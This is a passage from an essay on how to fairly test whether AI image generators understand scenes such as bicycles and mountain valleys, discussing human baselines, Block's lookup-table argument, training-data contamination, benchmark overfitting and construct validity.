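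A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone argues that a difference that remains after the test is adjusted in this way is more likely to be a deep one.

There is a fairly good human comparison for bicycles. In *The science of cycology*, Lawson (2006) gave people a simple sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She counted only errors that would seriously impair the bicycle. The most common was a chain around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. She also asked participants to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures.

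| Group | People | At least one error in drawing | At least one error in choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |

Lawson attributes most of the rise in the second row to the make-up of the group. Nearly all the participants who rarely or never cycled had once learned to ride, and most of the experts cycled every week.

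If one functional error shows that a system has no grasp of how bicycles work, then about half of the non-experts had none either. Lawson comes close to saying this when she calls most people's understanding of bicycles "sketchy and shallow". Marcus can still say that a model's understanding is shallow, but her results undermine the idea that such errors set machines apart from people. He concedes that the average person couldn't draw the tandem, though he adds that anyone who knows bicycles would see the faults.

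### The excuse of a shaky hand

An obvious reply is that most people's mistakes can be excused by poor drawing skill, but a model that can paint sunlight on a chrome spoke has all the skill it needs, so its mistakes must come from a lack of knowledge.

Lawson's participants made almost as many errors when they only had to choose a picture of a bicycle as when they drew one, so poor drawing was not the main cause. They didn't know, or couldn't remember, where the chain went.

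The reply also fails to distinguish rendering a surface from putting parts where they belong. When Davis objected to a cup full of holes, ChatGPT answered that a real one would leak immediately and offered to add a solid inner lining. The next picture had no visible lining. The system could render china well and say what was wrong with the cup, but that was not enough for it to correct the structure.

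The designer Gianluca Gimini separated the same two skills in people. He asked friends to draw bicycles from memory and then made realistic 3D renderings of their sketches, as The Magnet's *Why is it so hard to draw a bike from memory?* describes. Each rendering combines a professional's finish with an amateur's idea of a bicycle, so a viewer who judged the amateur's knowledge by the finish would greatly overestimate it.

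Researchers could give image generators Lawson's task almost unchanged. A model would complete the same sketch many times, choose from the same sets of four pictures, and then repeat the drawing with a photograph of a bicycle to copy. If it made far fewer errors with the photograph, as people did, its earlier errors would seem to come from poor recall. If it still drew the chain around both wheels, it would probably be unable to use the structure shown in the photograph, and would seem to differ from people much more deeply.

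Firestone describes such a result for networks that classify images. Researchers trained nine of them to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial. All nine did little better than chance, and neither limited visual acuity nor a restricted set of answers could explain the gap between the networks and people.

### Which human to compare with

A model that made a functional error in 20 percent of its bicycles would do better than Lawson's non-experts but worse than her cyclists. Anyone who reports that a model is "below human level" therefore needs to specify which group of people it was compared with.

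*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against anthropofabulation, the bias of scoring a machine against an inflated idea of human competence. In the landscape test, this would mean comparing the image generator with a geologist who never misreads a rock and can also paint. Few people meet that standard, and most of the 412 geoscientists in the experiment missed the geological history that the researchers had built into the seismic section.

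The standard for understanding can also be very low. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Alexander asked a five-year-old questions that Marcus had asked a language model. He suggested that people, too, have only messy approximations of a world model.

Whom a model should be compared with depends on the claim being tested. To support the claim that it knows as much about valleys as most people do, the tester needs sketches by lay people, graded only on where they put the water and rock. If the claim is that it can replace an illustrator, the tester should compare it with a painter working from the same written request. A painter who has studied rocks may still paint them wrongly, as the dispute over the *Virgin of the Rocks* illustrates. A claim of expert knowledge requires comparison with a geologist, but many geologists can't draw, so they should be allowed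 to choose between pictures or direct an artist.

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) call for rigorous comparisons in which people and algorithms do the same task. There seems to be no published study in which lay people, painters and geologists all draw a valley and the same graders score their drawings alongside generated ones. Without such a study, a model's score of 70 percent can't be compared with a human score.

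### A machine that looks everything up

Passing a test can also be misleading. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Their machine takes the first sentence a person types, finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It then does the same with each reply. The machine would seem intelligent for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

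Block was attacking the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. He considers the objection that his machine couldn't be built because it would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, and replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his conclusion, arguing that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

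A real generator is too small to store a picture for every prompt a tester might use. If a landscape prompt fixes 20 features, such as rock type and season, and each has ten options, there are 10²⁰ possible prompts. Storing a one-megabyte picture for each would take 10²⁶ bytes, a hundred trillion times the size of a one-terabyte model. A generator that drew valid rivers for a random sample of these prompts could not be looking up finished pictures. Block's argument shows that a pass doesn't guarantee understanding, but a pass may still be evidence of understanding.

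A generator could work in a way that falls somewhere between a lookup table and a geologist's reasoning. For example, it might join fragments of many photographs wherever their edges match, and in easy scenes the joins might rarely show. Block judges intelligence by how a machine produces its answers, but he doesn't require it to think as people do, since he would call Martians with quite different minds intelligent. To find out how a generator produces a landscape, researchers would have to change the network's internal representation of the ground's height and check whether the river moves in the image.

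### Scenes the model has seen

A generator can pass a test because the scene is easy to copy. Marcus (2025), in *Image generation*, found that Google's Imagen 4 could not draw a watch showing 3:20. He notes that watches in advertisements usually show 10:10. A tester who had asked for 10:10 could have concluded that the model knew how to set the hands of a watch.

Some landscape compositions are very common in pictures, such as a river running down the middle of a valley towards the camera, and a model can draw them correctly by repeating a familiar pattern. The tester should therefore report common and uncommon scenes separately and include some invented valleys, perhaps by creating new elevation models and describing them in words. Where the training pictures are public, searching them for near copies of the output would also help. If a model draws valid rivers in 90 percent of famous valleys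 and 60 percent of invented ones, the lower figure is the better guide to how it will perform on a new request.

### Training on the rubric

Publishing a rubric lets other people check the test, but developers can also use it for training. They can generate thousands of landscapes, keep those that meet every constraint and train the next model on them. If a model judges the images, the generator may also learn the errors that the judge misses.

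A test can lose its value even if nobody trains on it directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 tests of language models, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out that developers gradually select the methods that do well on a popular test. Suppose a team makes 20 versions of a generator, each with a true pass rate of 25 percent, and tries them all on the same 40 items. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 38 percent on average, a 13-point gain due only to luck.

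Training an image generator on geological rules is fair, because students also learn by being corrected, but the improvement should carry over to rules it wasn't trained on. To check this, a tester could write 40 rules, publish 20 and keep 20 secret. If scores rise from 60 to 90 percent on the published rules and from 60 to 85 percent on the secret ones when a new model is released, that model has probably learned something general about landscapes. If the score on the secret rules stays at 60 percent, the model has learned only to follow the published ones.

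Some of the secret rules should share a principle with the published ones. A model trained on the rule that scree matches the cliff above it might also match the boulders in a stream to the rock upstream, but there is little reason to expect that training to improve its drawings of glaciers.

### What the score is a score of

Bean and colleagues define construct validity as how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. Only 53 percent of the tests they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review covers language models, so the percentages for image tests may differ, but the same questions apply.

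The tester must first turn a broad idea into something countable. Wallach and colleagues divide this work into four levels, which a landscape test might apply as follows.

| Level | In a landscape test |
|---|---|
| Background concept | The model understands landscapes |
| Systematised concept | Asked for an ordinary mountain valley, with no geological hints, it draws one that breaks none of 12 listed rules |
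| Measurement instruments | 100 prompts, a rubric, three geologists, and real photographs to measure false alarms |
| Measurements | 62 of 100 pictures break no rule |

People who disagree with the result can now say which part they dispute. Marcus might accept the score of 62 but deny that the 12 rules capture understanding, while a geologist might accept the rules but think the markers applied them badly. Most reports on AI models would confuse these two objections because, as Wallach and colleagues complain, researchers tend to go straight from the broad idea to the scoring.

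The rules themselves should be ones that an attractive picture is unlikely to satisfy by accident. Suppose a model that has learned how water flows obeys a rule in 95 percent of pictures, and a model that only imitates photographs obeys it in 90 percent. Ten valid pictures in a row then favour the first explanation by only

(0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 to 1

If the imitator would obey the rule just half the time, the same ten pictures favour it by

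(0.95 / 0.50)¹⁰ ≈ 613 to 1

The rule that a river lies on the valley floor is probably a weaker test of understanding, because nearly every photograph obeys it. Better rules connect distant parts of the scene, such as the water level on both sides of a wood or the offset of several layers along one fault. Testing an older generator that draws good textures but poor geology can show how often a picture passes each rule by imitation alone.

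Geological validity also needs its own score, separate from appearance, which GeoR-Bench's strict accuracy doesn't provide. Wallach and colleagues recommend checking for discriminant validity, meaning that a measurement does not simply track some other quality. For landscapes, the tester could slightly blur or dull some valid photographs and mix them in with the other images. If these changes lower the geologists' scores for geology, those scores partly reflect how good the picture looks.

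Another check is predictive validity, or whether the score predicts performance outside the test. The textbook publisher's own geologist should reject fewer valleys drawn by a model that scored 62 percent than by one that scored 40 percent. If not, either the rules or the prompts don't represent the publisher's work.

### From rivers to bones and brakes

The 62 percent figure applies to ordinary mountain valleys. Extending it to deserts would be risky, and extending it to anatomy or engineering would be riskier, though headline writers often generalize this way about what AI "understands."

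Judging from the published scores, model rankings seem to carry over between fields better than failure rates do. The seven GeoR-Bench models whose scores appear in an earlier section rank in nearly the same order in geomorphology as on the whole test, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, though this is partly because the whole test includes geomorphology. But the best score in hydrology was more than twice the best in geomorphology, so even neighbouring fields can have very different failure rates.

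Other tests also give little support for generalising from one subject. On GRADE, Nano Banana Pro scored lower in geography than over all ten subjects. On KVBench, one Google model did better in geography or in history depending on the language of the prompts. These differences depend on the difficulty of the questions and how the judge scores answers, as well as on the model's ability, so they can't show that geology is harder to learn than history.

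Whether an error in one subject predicts errors in another should depend on its cause. If a model draws the wrong landform because it has never connected the word "riffle" with a stretch of shallow water, the error is not evidence about whether it can draw a knee. If it loses track of a river that passes behind some trees, it may also lose track of a tendon behind a bone or a bicycle chain behind the frame. Davis saw a similar problem with a bicycle chain in 2025, when ChatGPT could not draw an unbroken one on a bicycle without wheels.

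A tester could check directly whether failures in one field predict failures in another by writing matched sets of rules. One set would test whether rivers, tendons and chains continue correctly behind an obstacle, and another would test specialist names in the same three fields. If models that fail on hidden rivers also fail on hidden tendons more often than other models of similar overall ability, a landscape test would reveal something about how well models draw anatomy. The X-ray studies can't answer this question because they tested whether radiologists could spot fakes.
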